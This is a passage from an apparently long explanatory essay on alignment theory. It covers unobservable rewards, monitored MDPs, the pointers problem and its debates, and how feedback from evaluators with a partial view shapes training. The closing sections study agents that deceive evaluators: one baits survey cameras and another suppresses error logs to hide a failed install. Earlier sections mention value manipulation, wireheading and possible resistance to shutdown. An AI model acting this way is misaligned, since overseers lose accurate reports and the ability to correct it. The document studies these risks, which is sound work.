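Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the experiment's average duration from the state where it takes longest, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how varied the candidate reward functions are. $\tau$ is the largest difference that the starting state can make to the agent's total reward, and it is finite only if the agent can recover from any mistake. Learning is slow if the experiment takes long, if leaving a bad state loses a lot of reward, or if there are many different reward functions to tell apart.

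The last part of the formula shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. Going from $\gamma = 0.999$ to $\gamma = 0.999999$ reduces the bound by a factor of about 8. If the agent sees its reward at every step, the bound has a square root in place of the cube root and falls by a factor of about 22 for the same change in $\gamma$. The complexity of the dynamics affects only a smaller term, but Kosoy cautions that this term may matter in practice, because realistic models can have enormous numbers of states. The theorem doesn't yet cover the tiger managers, because she leaves to later work the case where the state itself is hidden.

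### What the restriction leaves out

Kosoy herself gives the example of an agent that must sacrifice itself for a result it will never see. A bodyguard robot may be able to save its client only by stepping in front of the bullets. Her theory assumes that actions and observations go on forever, so she represents the robot's destruction as a special observation that repeats from then on, whether the client lives or dies. All cases in which the robot is destroyed are therefore one instrumental state with one reward, say $c$ per step.

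If the robot gets 1 for each step in which the client is alive, no value of $c$ produces sensible behaviour. If $c$ is 0, the robot gains nothing after its destruction from having saved the client. If $c$ is above 0, the robot would rather be destroyed than go on without a client, and it would step in front of the bullets just as readily if they would pass through it and kill the client anyway.

Kosoy considers letting the robot model itself as a "ghost" that still sees the room after the robot is destroyed but can no longer affect it. The client's survival would then change the predictions. She calls this approach very fragile. She sees more promise in an external advisor who knows which irreversible actions are worth taking, though she has not proved that this works. She speculates that people who die for others may be following their society's advice in the same way. On that model, it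 makes sense for an individual to sacrifice themselves but not for humanity as a whole to do so, since nobody would be left to advise it.

People value other things that the rule excludes. They write wills and worry about how their grandchildren will live after their own deaths. Someone who cares whether insects feel pain may think that two theories of insect feeling could predict the same behaviour and nerve activity, and still want the one without pain to be true. If Browning and Veit are right about how much science can measure, few cases of animal suffering will be like this. The missing friend is a borderline case. He meets the condition if some search would find him, so whether his happiness may count depends on what the searcher can do. This is a strange account of value, because losing the passport needed for the search shouldn't change what a person may care about.

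The restriction is much easier to defend as a condition for learning. Suppose the agent in the two-action example starts out 70% confident in $T_+$. It can coherently value the good state, always choose $a_+$, and expect a reward of 0.7 per step after the first. But it can't improve on its initial belief, and no proof about learning will show that it does well if that belief is wrong. Kosoy accepts this tradeoff, noting that unobservable rewards would handle the bodyguard easily but would mean giving up learnability and the analysis of regret.

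### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; Kosoy dates it to 2016) studies a simpler setting, in which the agent sees the reward for a step only if it incurs a fixed query cost $c$. Kosoy treats this as a special case of her setting where the experiment is instantaneous and its cost is always the same. The main problem is to decide how much a query is worth over the long run.

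Suppose an agent chooses between two options at each step. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. The agent sees a reward only if it makes a query, which subtracts 2 from its total reward. Without queries, it expects 0.5 per step whatever it chooses. If it tries the uncertain option once and queries the reward, it can choose the better option from then on and expects 0.75 per step. The query adds an expected 0.25 for each remaining step, so it is worthwhile only if more than eight steps remain after it.

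With noisy rewards and many options, each query also changes the value of every later query. Krueger and colleagues report that the exact value of the information is intractable to compute even for problems without changing states, so they propose and test several rules of thumb. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to planning with a state that includes the agent's belief about the unknown rewards. In one of the paper's test problems, the agent should query everywhere, because every reward is relevant to its first decision.

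### When no one is watching

A fixed fee is a poor description of a household robot whose owner goes out. The owner would scold it for spilling water on the floor, but if nobody is home, the robot gets no feedback at all. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the robot should not take silence to mean that the owner doesn't mind. They split the problem into an environment, which produces a reward $r^e_t$ at every step, and a monitor, which determines what the agent sees of it:

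$$\hat r^e_t = M(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t).$$

The monitor has its own state $s^m_t$, such as whether the owner is home, and its own actions $a^m_t$, such as asking for feedback. It outputs $\hat r^e_t$, which is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, for "unobservable". Monitoring may also have its own reward $r^m_t$, which is usually negative. The agent sees the states of both the environment and the monitor, and tries to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e_t + r^m_t$, including every $r^e_t$ that it never sees. The agent knows the state but may not know whether it is good, whereas in a POMDP the difficulty is to identify the state.

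Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling $\bot$ on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal earns 1, monitoring costs 0.2 per step, and in two of the three tasks some cells carry a penalty of 10. In the "button" task, the agent can't simply ask for monitoring but has to walk to a button that switches it on and off. They ran each method 100 times, and it always settled on the same behaviour within 10,000 steps:

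| Treatment of an unseen reward | Simple grid | Grid with penalties | Penalties and a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Pays for monitoring as it reaches the goal | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored | Crosses penalty cells and switches monitoring on |
| Learn nothing from that step | Pays at every step | Pays at every step | Moves at random when monitoring is off |
| Learn separate values for environment and monitor, then maximise their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Walks into a wall in one corner |
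| Learn separate values, then put the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Never switches monitoring off |
| Predict it with a learned reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

Counting unseen rewards as zero is the most worrying of these failures, because the agent then acts as if unreported penalties didn't exist. The reward model avoids this by averaging the observed rewards for each environment state and action, and using that average whenever the reward is hidden. The model's inputs don't include whether the owner is home, so the robot learns from monitored spills that unmonitored ones are bad too.

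Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to return to every combination of environment and monitor states, the monitor must have some chance of showing the reward for every action in every environment state, and any reward it shows must be the true one. The method learns more slowly than an agent that always sees the environment's reward, which converged up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

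Exploration is harder too. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a case in which the best policy is to walk to a rewarding cell with the monitor off. To discover that the cell is rewarding, the agent first has to turn on monitoring, which incurs a penalty, by pressing a button that the best policy never presses.

Parisi and colleagues call a problem unsolvable when some reward can never be seen and no single policy is best for every reward function that fits the data. Kosoy's two-action world has the same defect. Her theory disallows such a reward, but an agent can instead keep the reward and assume the worst about its value. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more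 than the gold. It can never observe what happens on the left. After enough attempts, it rules out going left and takes the gold. This is the best outcome it can guarantee, but it would make the same choice if the chest were there.

### Guessing the reward where it can't be seen

A table of averages works for nine cells but not for realistic problems. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replace the table with a neural network that predicts the reward from the environment state and action, including for states in which the agent has never seen a reward. They test it on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The plants slowly dry out again over the 100 steps of each episode.

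In the first task, the robot can ask for monitoring, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The task has more than $10^{21}$ states, far too many for a table. Over ten runs, the robot with a reward model came close to the best possible score and soon stopped asking. One baseline, which counts unseen rewards as zero, asked constantly. The other, which ignores steps with unseen rewards, asked whenever it watered a plant.

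The second task has no request action, and only the left half of the room is monitored. The network learned from the left half, and the robot watered the plants on the right just as well. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this by dividing the network's average squared error where rewards are hidden by its error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004, so the predictions were about equally good in both halves. (The 2025 preprint of the study describes the same tasks but doesn't include this measure.)

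The formal definition counts a task as solvable only if some policy would be best under every reward consistent with the data. This task is unsolvable by that definition, because the robot's data would be the same if the plants on the right needed no water. The network's success doesn't contradict this, because it came from treating plants on the right like plants on the left, which is correct in this simulation.

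The third task breaks the assumption. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering a cactus gives a reward of −1. The robot's input distinguishes a cactus (0,1,1) from an ordinary plant (1,1,0), but the robot never sees the penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The error ratio exceeded two billion, which makes the error on the cacti seem larger than it was, since mistaking a reward of −1 for +1 gives a squared error of only 4. The error in the monitored half must therefore have been almost zero, so checking the network's predictions there would not have revealed its mistake about the cacti.

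Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this "overgeneralization" and try to limit it by making the robot cautious. They train 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to give similar outputs for familiar plants and different outputs for strange ones. The learning program repeatedly draws ten networks and scores the robot's behaviour with each. In the more cautious of two versions, it improves the behaviour according to the network that gives the lowest score. In the other, it uses the average of the five lowest.

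They tested this in a "botanical garden", where the monitored half contains plants and cacti and the unmonitored half adds plants with five new codes. The robot with a single reward network watered plants with the code 1,0,0 about four times per episode (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0 over 30 runs), perhaps because that code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The more cautious robot watered them about a fifth as often, but watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often. No version of the robot ever watered plants with two of the new codes.

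The method works as its designers intended, but its caution depends on the networks disagreeing. If all 500 networks made the same mistake about a cactus, even the most pessimistic prediction would favor watering it. Caution can also do harm that the watering counts don't measure. A new plant may need water, and a robot that leaves it dry will never learn of its mistake, like the agent that never goes left for the treasure.

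Both the convergence proof and the plant experiments assume that any reward the monitor shows is true. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and deliberately false rewards to future work. Human monitors will often break this assumption without meaning to. An owner who comes home to a dry floor may praise the robot for careful work, unaware that it spilled a bucket of water there that morning.

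## Human values as functions of variables in human models of the world

An owner who praises a robot for keeping the floor dry may be wrong about what happened. She wanted the floor to stay dry, whatever she came to believe about it. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth concludes that a wish like this refers to variables in her own model of the world, which makes it hard to say what another agent would have to do to fulfil it.

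### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility and has a model of causes and effects. If $X$ stands for all the variables in the model and $X_a$ for the agent's action, the agent chooses the action $x_a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid do(X_a = x_a)\,].$$

The word "do" means that the agent sets the variable rather than observing it. A wet umbrella is evidence of rain, but wetting one doesn't cause rain. In the invented reserve, the variables are the manager's action, the richness of the reserve and the camera report. Real people are less orderly than such an agent, but Wentworth accepts the simplification because it lets him trace several apparently different failures to one cause.

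The next premise is that people observe very few of the variables in their models. Their senses detect light and sound, but their models contain trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

Utility depends on the true values of these hidden variables. As with the friend who disappeared, the person acts on the expectation $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$ but cares about $u(X)$ itself, and may never learn its value.

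A POMDP with a hidden-state reward can represent all of this. The last premise goes further by placing the variables in the person's model, so the world may contain nothing that matches them. For example, someone can want ghosts to be happy, or can have a concept of a perpetual motion machine. Wentworth doubts that "the true value" of such a variable means anything outside the model.

People therefore seem to care about the actual state of the world, but their values are defined over variables in their own models, which may not match anything in the world. The input to those values can't be a complete physical description either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The *pointers problem* is to find which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the hidden variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond".

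A variable in a person's model of the world sometimes has a counterpart in a very different model. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree reveals something about others. An alien with a very different model could notice this too. But in general, if an AI trying to help a person uses that person's model, its predictions may be wrong, and if it uses its own, the person's utility function may have no defined inputs.

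### Valuing people one never thinks about

A model of the whole world must fit inside a brain that is a small part of that world. Wentworth uses *lazy evaluation*, a technique from programming, to explain how this is possible. A program can represent the endless list of even numbers by storing a rule and computing only the entries it needs. People's models seem to work similarly. To guess whether the bakery is open, a person can think about the day of the week without thinking about most of the rest of the world.

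Values can be lazy too. Suppose utility is a sum over everyone alive,

$$u(X) = \sum_i f(X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the happiness of person $i$. If a decision affects only person 3, the agent has to compare only the values of $f(X_3)$. If one option gives 5 and the other 3, the difference is 2 whatever the total is. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about the stranger, because hardly any of their choices has a predictable effect there.

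In a comment on a later essay, Wentworth adds that people probably can't evaluate their values at all. They only compare actions whose effects differ in fairly simple ways. This is usually enough for a person, but an AI whose plans affect millions of lives would need comparisons that no one has had to make.

### Pictures, actions and strangers

An AI might show people pictures from possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a little-noticed country. The AI doesn't know that the genocide matters, so it doesn't highlight it. People notice a mass grave only if a picture shows one, usually in a news report, and they then rank that world low. Wentworth fears the AI will infer that people want genocides kept out of the news.

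Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose pictures of a world where a massacre happened show a grave with probability 0.3 if the press is free and 0.01 if it is censored. People rate a world 0 if they see a grave and 1 otherwise. Censoring the press then gives an average rating of 0.99, even if the massacre happens. Keeping the press free and preventing the massacre nine times out of ten gives $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97$.

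One remedy is to have people rank the AI's possible actions instead, so that the ranking doesn't depend on which pictures it shows. Wentworth replies that this would work for ideal reasoners with accurate models, but that people fall short of this ideal. They can't work out all the consequences of an action, and their models may predict the consequences wrongly even with unlimited thought. Their models may also not include the action at all, as a premodern thinker's model would not have included genetic engineering. It is even unclear what an accurate model would be here, because people normally test a model by how well it predicts what they will see and hear, while the ranking depends on its hidden variables.

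An AI could also infer what people value from what they do. But most people's choices will never noticeably affect a stranger on another continent. Someone who cares deeply about such strangers would therefore behave the same as someone who cares nothing for them, and the AI couldn't tell which of them cares.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had warned that errors in an AI's model can distort the values it infers. Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental, because the person's model may also be wrong and designers can't choose that model.

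One reader objected that a very capable AI will understand what people mean by English words, so describing a concept in a sentence is enough to find it in the AI's model. Language models have since made the claim about understanding much easier to accept. Wentworth answered that understanding doesn't determine what the AI is trained to do. Suppose an AI is trained to make someone press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion power plant design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

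The reader then proposed treating this as a separate "motivation problem". An alien might learn our concept of happiness from a long conversation and still not care whether anyone is happy. Wentworth accepts that the pointers problem excludes some problems, including whether a system pursues the goal its designers specified. But he thinks it does include specifying the goal fully enough that a system following it would do what people meant.

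### Five problems that people run together

Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the word "pointers", thought that readers were treating several related problems as one. His follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), separates them:

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | What would it mean to judge options better than people now can? |
| Compressed pointers | How can a little information direct a system to learn human values? |
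| Identifiability | Would unlimited data on behaviour single out the values behind it? |
| Ontology mismatch | How can a system serve values that refer to things missing from its own model? |
| Manipulation | What stops a system from changing people's values into ones that are easier to satisfy? |

Demski reads Wentworth's essay as mainly about ontology mismatch, with some discussion of amplified values. The hidden genocide example illustrates the amplification problem, since people would rank that world correctly if they could take in all of it. The example of the unseen strangers raises the identifiability problem. Goodhart's law is part of the background, and Demski takes it to mean that optimising an approximate value function is almost never good enough.

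Researchers have defined an amplified judgement as the answer a person would give with help from other people who themselves had such help, as the winning side of an ideal debate between AIs with human judges, and as what people would want if they knew more and had grown up together for longer. The debate definition assumes that every bad plan has a flaw that a debater could put into words. Demski is pessimistic about this, because people with enough time to reflect might find morally important features of a plan that are too complex for any debate to bring out.

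A compressed pointer is a goal such as "cooperate with this person", which can be far simpler than the person's values. A system could adopt such a goal before knowing much about people. But a system still uncertain about the values it serves may gain by altering them, a risk Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. In the easy version, an agent such as AIXI seizes its own reward signal.

One answer to the hard version is for the system to serve the person's values as they are at this moment, which no later action can change. Hibbard's proposal to judge outcomes by the values of people at a different time has the same purpose. A system that always serves the person's current values changes its goal whenever those values change. Fixing the values at the moment someone switches the system on avoids this, but the system might then resist that person's later wish to shut it down.

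Another proposal, which Demski thinks comes from Stuart Armstrong, is to delete the routes of manipulation from the AI's model before it plans. Demski points out that this makes the model false. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room, hear the same words and are equally easy to influence, but the AI must plan as if Sally were immune. It may then expect them to react differently and make plans that fail when they don't.

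### When one variable is really several

Depression is Demski's main example of ontology mismatch. People talk as if it were a single condition that causes bad sleep, low mood, tiredness and so on, but Demski says many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another.

A single hidden variable is attractive because it can describe the data with fewer numbers. For example, if five symptoms can each be present or absent, a full table of how often each combination occurs requires 31 numbers. If a hidden condition explains all the correlations, 11 are enough, one for how common the condition is and two for each symptom's chance of occurring with and without it. Demski lists a good fit to the data, a short description and fast computation as practical reasons to introduce a hidden variable, and supposes that brains evolved to use similar criteria.

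But someone who believes in the hidden variable believes in an extra fact, which could in principle vary even if all five symptoms stayed the same. That person may come to care about this fact. The two models can also disagree about treatment. If one underlying condition causes both bad sleep and low mood, a pill that restores only sleep won't improve mood. If bad sleep and low mood worsen each other, the same pill may improve both.

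Now suppose that people could not understand the more detailed account, but an AI used it and had no variable for depression. If they asked the AI to eliminate depression, it should not aim to convince them that depression is gone. But if it adopted their model instead, it would choose worse treatments than it could have.

### Translating values or tracking the truth

Wentworth's approach is to translate between the two models as if they were languages, so the AI acts on whatever in its own model best corresponds to "depression" in ours. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right. There may be no good translation, and in that case he wants the AI to fail gracefully instead of acting on the best of the bad ones. He also sees no strong reason why the people being helped should want a translation.

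He therefore starts from what people can judge. They can't follow the AI's account of depression, but they can watch what it does, examine how its designers built it, and decide whether they think its estimates are reliable. His criterion is that an AI should use models which, "according to human beliefs, track the things we care about well". In the person's own model, the AI's estimate of the hidden variable must be robustly correlated with the true value. Matching the person's estimate is not enough, because the AI could do that by fooling the person.

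It may seem odd that people could trust someone else's estimate of their own concept more than theirs. Demski imagines a psychiatrist with a doctorate in research psychology and a good grasp of philosophy, who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would accept this expert's judgement of who is depressed over their own. Suppose you think the expert is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, with independent errors and even odds beforehand. When the two of you disagree, the probability that the expert is right is

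$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79.$$

The criterion also addresses part of the amplification problem, since it defines what makes one model "better" than another. Demski accepts that this standard is subjective. Hidden variables may not objectively exist, so people have to decide what would count as a more accurate account of them.

Much then depends on how people come to trust the AI. The psychiatrist has a record of patients who got better. No such record exists for a variable that no one ever checks, such as the happiness of a friend who disappeared, so an AI could gain people's trust by being convincing without being accurate.

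The two positions have moved closer. In a comment under Demski's essay, Wentworth praises the criterion in particular and says he had reached a similar position. He also now thinks that a solution should specify when a person would defer to the AI's model. But he still expects there to be a general method for matching variables that reports an error when nothing matches, and he looks for it in his later work on "natural latents".

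### When a valued variable drops out

The ghost example understandably confused many readers, because if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy. In the earlier formula, a sum over the happiness of ghosts has no terms, so it is zero whatever anyone does and doesn't affect decisions. One reader added that he wants ghosts to be happy if they exist, and can hold this preference while believing that they don't.

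Demski changes the example to create a real difficulty. In a hypothetical society, almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they explain honesty, diligence and not killing relatives as ways of doing so. If they value honesty only because it pleases ghosts, they lose their reason for it when they learn that ghosts don't exist. They might keep all their other values and drop only the explanation. They might drop everything they had justified by ghosts, which would leave them with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have reached without believing in ghosts.

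Even this needn't be a problem for an AI that can predict how they would update. Demski's final version therefore adds that the people expect to settle on something but have no confidence that it would be good, and want to think carefully first. Predicting what they would do then doesn't show what they value. "You need philosophical help to figure out how to update", he writes, and he calls this the essence of ontology mismatch.

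Turner doubts that this happens much. He argues that only a few of a person's values take ghosts as an input, and that the others would still lead the person to protect their family. He isn't especially worried that one could invent a mind in which most values depend on a variable that later disappears. He is probably right about ghosts for most people today. The harder cases are concepts that many values share, and Demski worries that few of the things people value are "real" in a strict physical sense.

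Another reader observes that the motive for even a small ritual can be unclear. A man who lights incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because he likes the smell, and some of these motives would remain if he stopped believing in ghosts.

In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy replies that a person starts with many hypotheses rather than one fixed model, and learns which is right. She proposes defining the person's reward $r$ on a coarse model, with states such as "the calf suffers" and "the calf does not". Every detailed hypothesis comes with a map $\iota$ from its own states to the coarse ones, so that state $s$ has reward $r(\iota(s))$. Suffering can then have a value under two theories of the nervous system that disagree about everything else. The coarse model never changes, so it must be loose enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be like. Kosoy leaves open what such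 an agent can be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

Wentworth returned to the question in January 2025, writing that most goals presuppose some pattern in the world. A farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order assumes that there is an order. If the hens peck one another in a circle, no hen is third. The farmer can then try to make them form an order, or go back to whatever made him want a third-ranked hen. The members of the ghost society can only do the second, which may be why they need so much help.

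He also argues that such failures are rarer than they seem. A pattern can be real even if it is only approximate, as a pecking order is when it contains a few circles. A pattern also still exists when a more detailed description is available. Temperature, for example, is well defined even for a gas that physicists can describe molecule by molecule. If depression is like temperature, the detailed account explains it without undermining people's wish to be rid of it.

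### Whether people have utility functions

Turner thinks people don't have utility functions, whereas the argument so far assumes they do, even if nobody can write them down. In comments on Demski's essay, he describes values as "shards", influences that make particular thoughts and decisions more or less likely. An ice-cream shard, for example, makes someone more likely to buy ice cream. It would be absurd to say that this shard really values avoiding ice cream but is perfectly irrational and always pushes the wrong way. Yet methods that divide a person into values, beliefs and errors have to rule out such readings, and Turner thinks values and rationality can't be separated that neatly.

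Demski regards much of this as a dispute about language. He doesn't like utility functions either, partly because it is unclear what they are functions of. Wentworth gives a stronger reply to a similar complaint, that people's preferences leave many options unranked. A group of utility maximisers can represent such preferences by ranking two options only when all members agree. Each member's utility still depends on hidden variables in the person's model, so the pointers problem applies to each of them.

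One reader argues that there is no unique set of human values. He compares looking for one to asking for the true fraction that approximates $\pi$. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, and which is better depends on the use. He thinks people's values likewise depend on how one chooses to model them. Wentworth answers with the example of a robot that he has programmed with a utility function. Someone could describe the robot as a circuit or as software, and might attribute different goals to it each time, but "the utility function I programmed" still refers to one thing. The example shows that there can be a definite answer even when a system can be described at several levels, but it doesn't show that people resemble the robot, since no one programmed a utility function into them.

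In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell tried to fill this gap by suggesting that the brain treats its own feelings of reward as evidence about what is valuable. If pleasant feelings keep occurring around sports cars and nothing else explains them, the brain concludes that it values sports cars. This is close to de Font Reaulx's proposal that rewards are observations of a latent value. Their account would explain why people can value things that didn't exist when their brains evolved, and why most people avoid heroin despite the reward it gives. Wentworth thinks the account is testable, and says that if it isn't even roughly true of people, "human values" in his sense may not exist.

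### Preferences over propositions

One can keep most of expected-utility theory without treating utility as a function of complete worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues against what he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent has a utility for each one, and a computer could calculate that utility to any desired accuracy. A utility function on arrangements of quarks would have to contain its own detectors for beauty and consciousness.

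He prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which probabilities and utilities attach to events, that is, to propositions the agent can think about. There need be no complete worlds underneath. The utilities only have to fit together. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then

$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to tigers surviving in the wild, an outcome it values at 10, and probability 0.2 to tigers surviving only in zoos, an outcome it values at 2. Then it values "tigers survive" at $(6+0.4)/0.8 = 8$. The agent could divide "in the wild" into further cases, and keep dividing, without ever reaching a full description of the universe. Tables and tigers have the same standing as quarks because the agent infers all of them from its senses.

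The framework also allows preferences that reductive utility rules out. Suppose pressing a button on any day has utility 10, and never pressing it has utility −10. No program can compute this utility from a complete record of the world, because after any number of days without a press, the button may still be pressed later. For the same reason, Kosoy's continuity condition excludes the alarm that may ring one day. But an agent can easily update its expected utility. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at first, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two.

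A reviewer commenting below the essay agrees that the ontology problem is real but thinks Demski's proposal only hints at a solution. Demski would still have to specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and explain how their utilities change as the agent learns. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and says that another theory handles changing ontologies while keeping a utility function.

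The framework helps with the pointers problem by removing the need to translate "tigers survive" into physics, just as people have learned about atoms without changing what they want for tigers. But the proposition belongs to one agent's language, and a second agent that wants to help must still find out which of its own propositions, if any, means the same.

### Approving policies instead of outcomes

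Perhaps people don't need to share any variables with an AI if they can judge how it acts. Demski had already argued in *Policy Alignment* that an AI that learns and optimises a person's utility function is still not perfectly aligned with them. He would have the AI follow a policy that the person expects, based on their own beliefs, to turn out well.

The two can differ. In one of his examples, an AI can take all or half of the money in a box. A predictor put in \$1,000 if it foresaw that the AI would take half, and \$10 otherwise. The AI already knows how much is inside, so if it maximises the person's utility according to its own beliefs, it takes everything and gets \$10. From the person's point of view, the amount in the box depends on how the AI decides, and a policy of taking half brings in \$500.

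Critics asked how such an AI could do better than the person whose approval it needs. Demski replied with an example about lottery tickets. If the person thinks the AI's confidence about lotteries is reliable, they will approve a policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI is confident the ticket will win, which lets the AI use knowledge the person lacks. If they think the AI is deluded about lotteries, it shouldn't buy, however sure it is. In her review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy raises the same puzzle for an AI that shares the person's initial beliefs. Her solution is to give the AI different ways to observe and act, including a computer it can program.

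Many readers disliked the idea of tying a powerful system to human beliefs, which are often badly wrong. Demski now says he means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, not beliefs extracted from their current brains or behaviour. This makes the proposal more attractive but harder to carry out, because someone has to work out what people would endorse.

Approving policies also raises the difficulties that Wentworth found in ranking actions. People have to understand a policy well enough to have some expectation of what it will do. A farmer in 1400 could have approved "do whatever makes the harvest larger", but if an AI had described its plan to edit the genes of his wheat, nothing in his model of the world would have matched the description. He could only have trusted the AI or refused, unless someone found a way to translate the plan into terms he understood.

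## What feedback from evaluators with a partial view rewards and reveals

People who approve an AI's policy, and people whose comparisons developers use to train agents, still have to judge by what they can see. An evaluator reads the report or watches the clip and guesses the rest. The gaps in her view would only slow the training down if her wrong guesses cancelled out, and in the invented reserve they don't.

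### Approving a report

An evaluator who sees only the survey report, and not what the manager did, believes with probability 0.82 that the reserve is rich after a high report and with probability 0.11 after a low one. If her approval equals her belief, baiting earns 0.82 every time. Protecting produces a high report with probability 0.725, so on average it earns

$$0.725 \times 0.82 + 0.275 \times 0.11 \approx 0.62.$$

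| Action | Average approval | Chance that the reserve is rich |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Bait the cameras | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Her reasoning would be sound if the manager had left the reserve alone. If she knew the action, her average approval would match the true chances in the table, and protecting would rank first.

Suspecting bait does not protect her as well as knowing about it would. Suppose she thinks the manager baits half the time and protects the other half. A high report now raises her belief only to 0.68, and a low one leaves it at 0.27. Baiting still scores higher than protecting, 0.68 to 0.57. A low report proves that nobody baited the cameras, but it is also bad news about the forest. So however strongly she suspects bait, she prefers a high report to a low one, and baiting always produces a high one.

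### What the comparisons train

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what such evaluators train in general. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training an agent on people's comparisons. An episode is a sequence of states $\vec s$, but the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations $\vec o$. Let $G(\vec s)$ be the episode's true total reward and $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ the probability that she gives to each possible sequence of states after what she has seen. She then values the episode at

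$$V(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s),$$

and compares episodes by the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\beta V$ in place of the total reward. A higher $\beta$ means fewer random answers. Her beliefs may come from careful Bayesian reasoning or from prejudice, as long as the probabilities add up to 1.

The developers fit a reward as if she had seen the states themselves. Suppose each state always produces the same observation, so that $\vec O(\vec s)$ is what she sees when $\vec s$ happens. With unlimited comparisons the developers then recover, up to a constant,

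$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = V(\vec O(\vec s)),$$

which is how good the episode looks to her. Training on this maximises its average, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true reward $J$. Lang and colleagues show that the result carries over to direct preference optimization, a popular method that adjusts the agent from the comparisons without fitting a separate reward.

In one case, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$. If the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly, her errors average out to zero, as with the belief reward in a POMDP. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Such an evaluator wouldn't need to watch the agent, since she could calculate how well the policy does.

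### The silent log

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and receives a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The total reward becomes 11 if that installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages, and hiding a failure this way lowers the total by a further $r$.

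The evaluator reads only the log, which looks the same after a hidden failure as when the agent stopped after the driver. Let $p_H$ be the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees this silent log. She values the log at $1 - p_H(5+r)$. The following figures assume that the installation succeeds half the time, $r = 1$ and $p_H = 0.5$.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True expected total | How good it looks |
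|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

Evaluators rate a visible failure at −4 and a silent log at −2, so suppressing errors gains two points of approval whenever the installation fails. Training therefore favours suppression, even though its true reward is lower.

The evaluator's suspicion can help here. If $p_H$ is above $5/(5+r)$, or about 0.83 in this case, the silent log looks worse than an error message, so normal logging scores higher. Lang and colleagues fitted rewards to a simulated evaluator's answers and trained agents on them, and the agents switched behaviour at the predicted threshold.

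But a suspicious evaluator can reward the wrong action when the agent has hidden nothing. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Trying it is worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop at the driver, which is worth 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, she values stopping at −4.4. Training then favours a visible attempt, even though it fails 90% of the time, because she knows that a visible attempt isn't hiding a failure.

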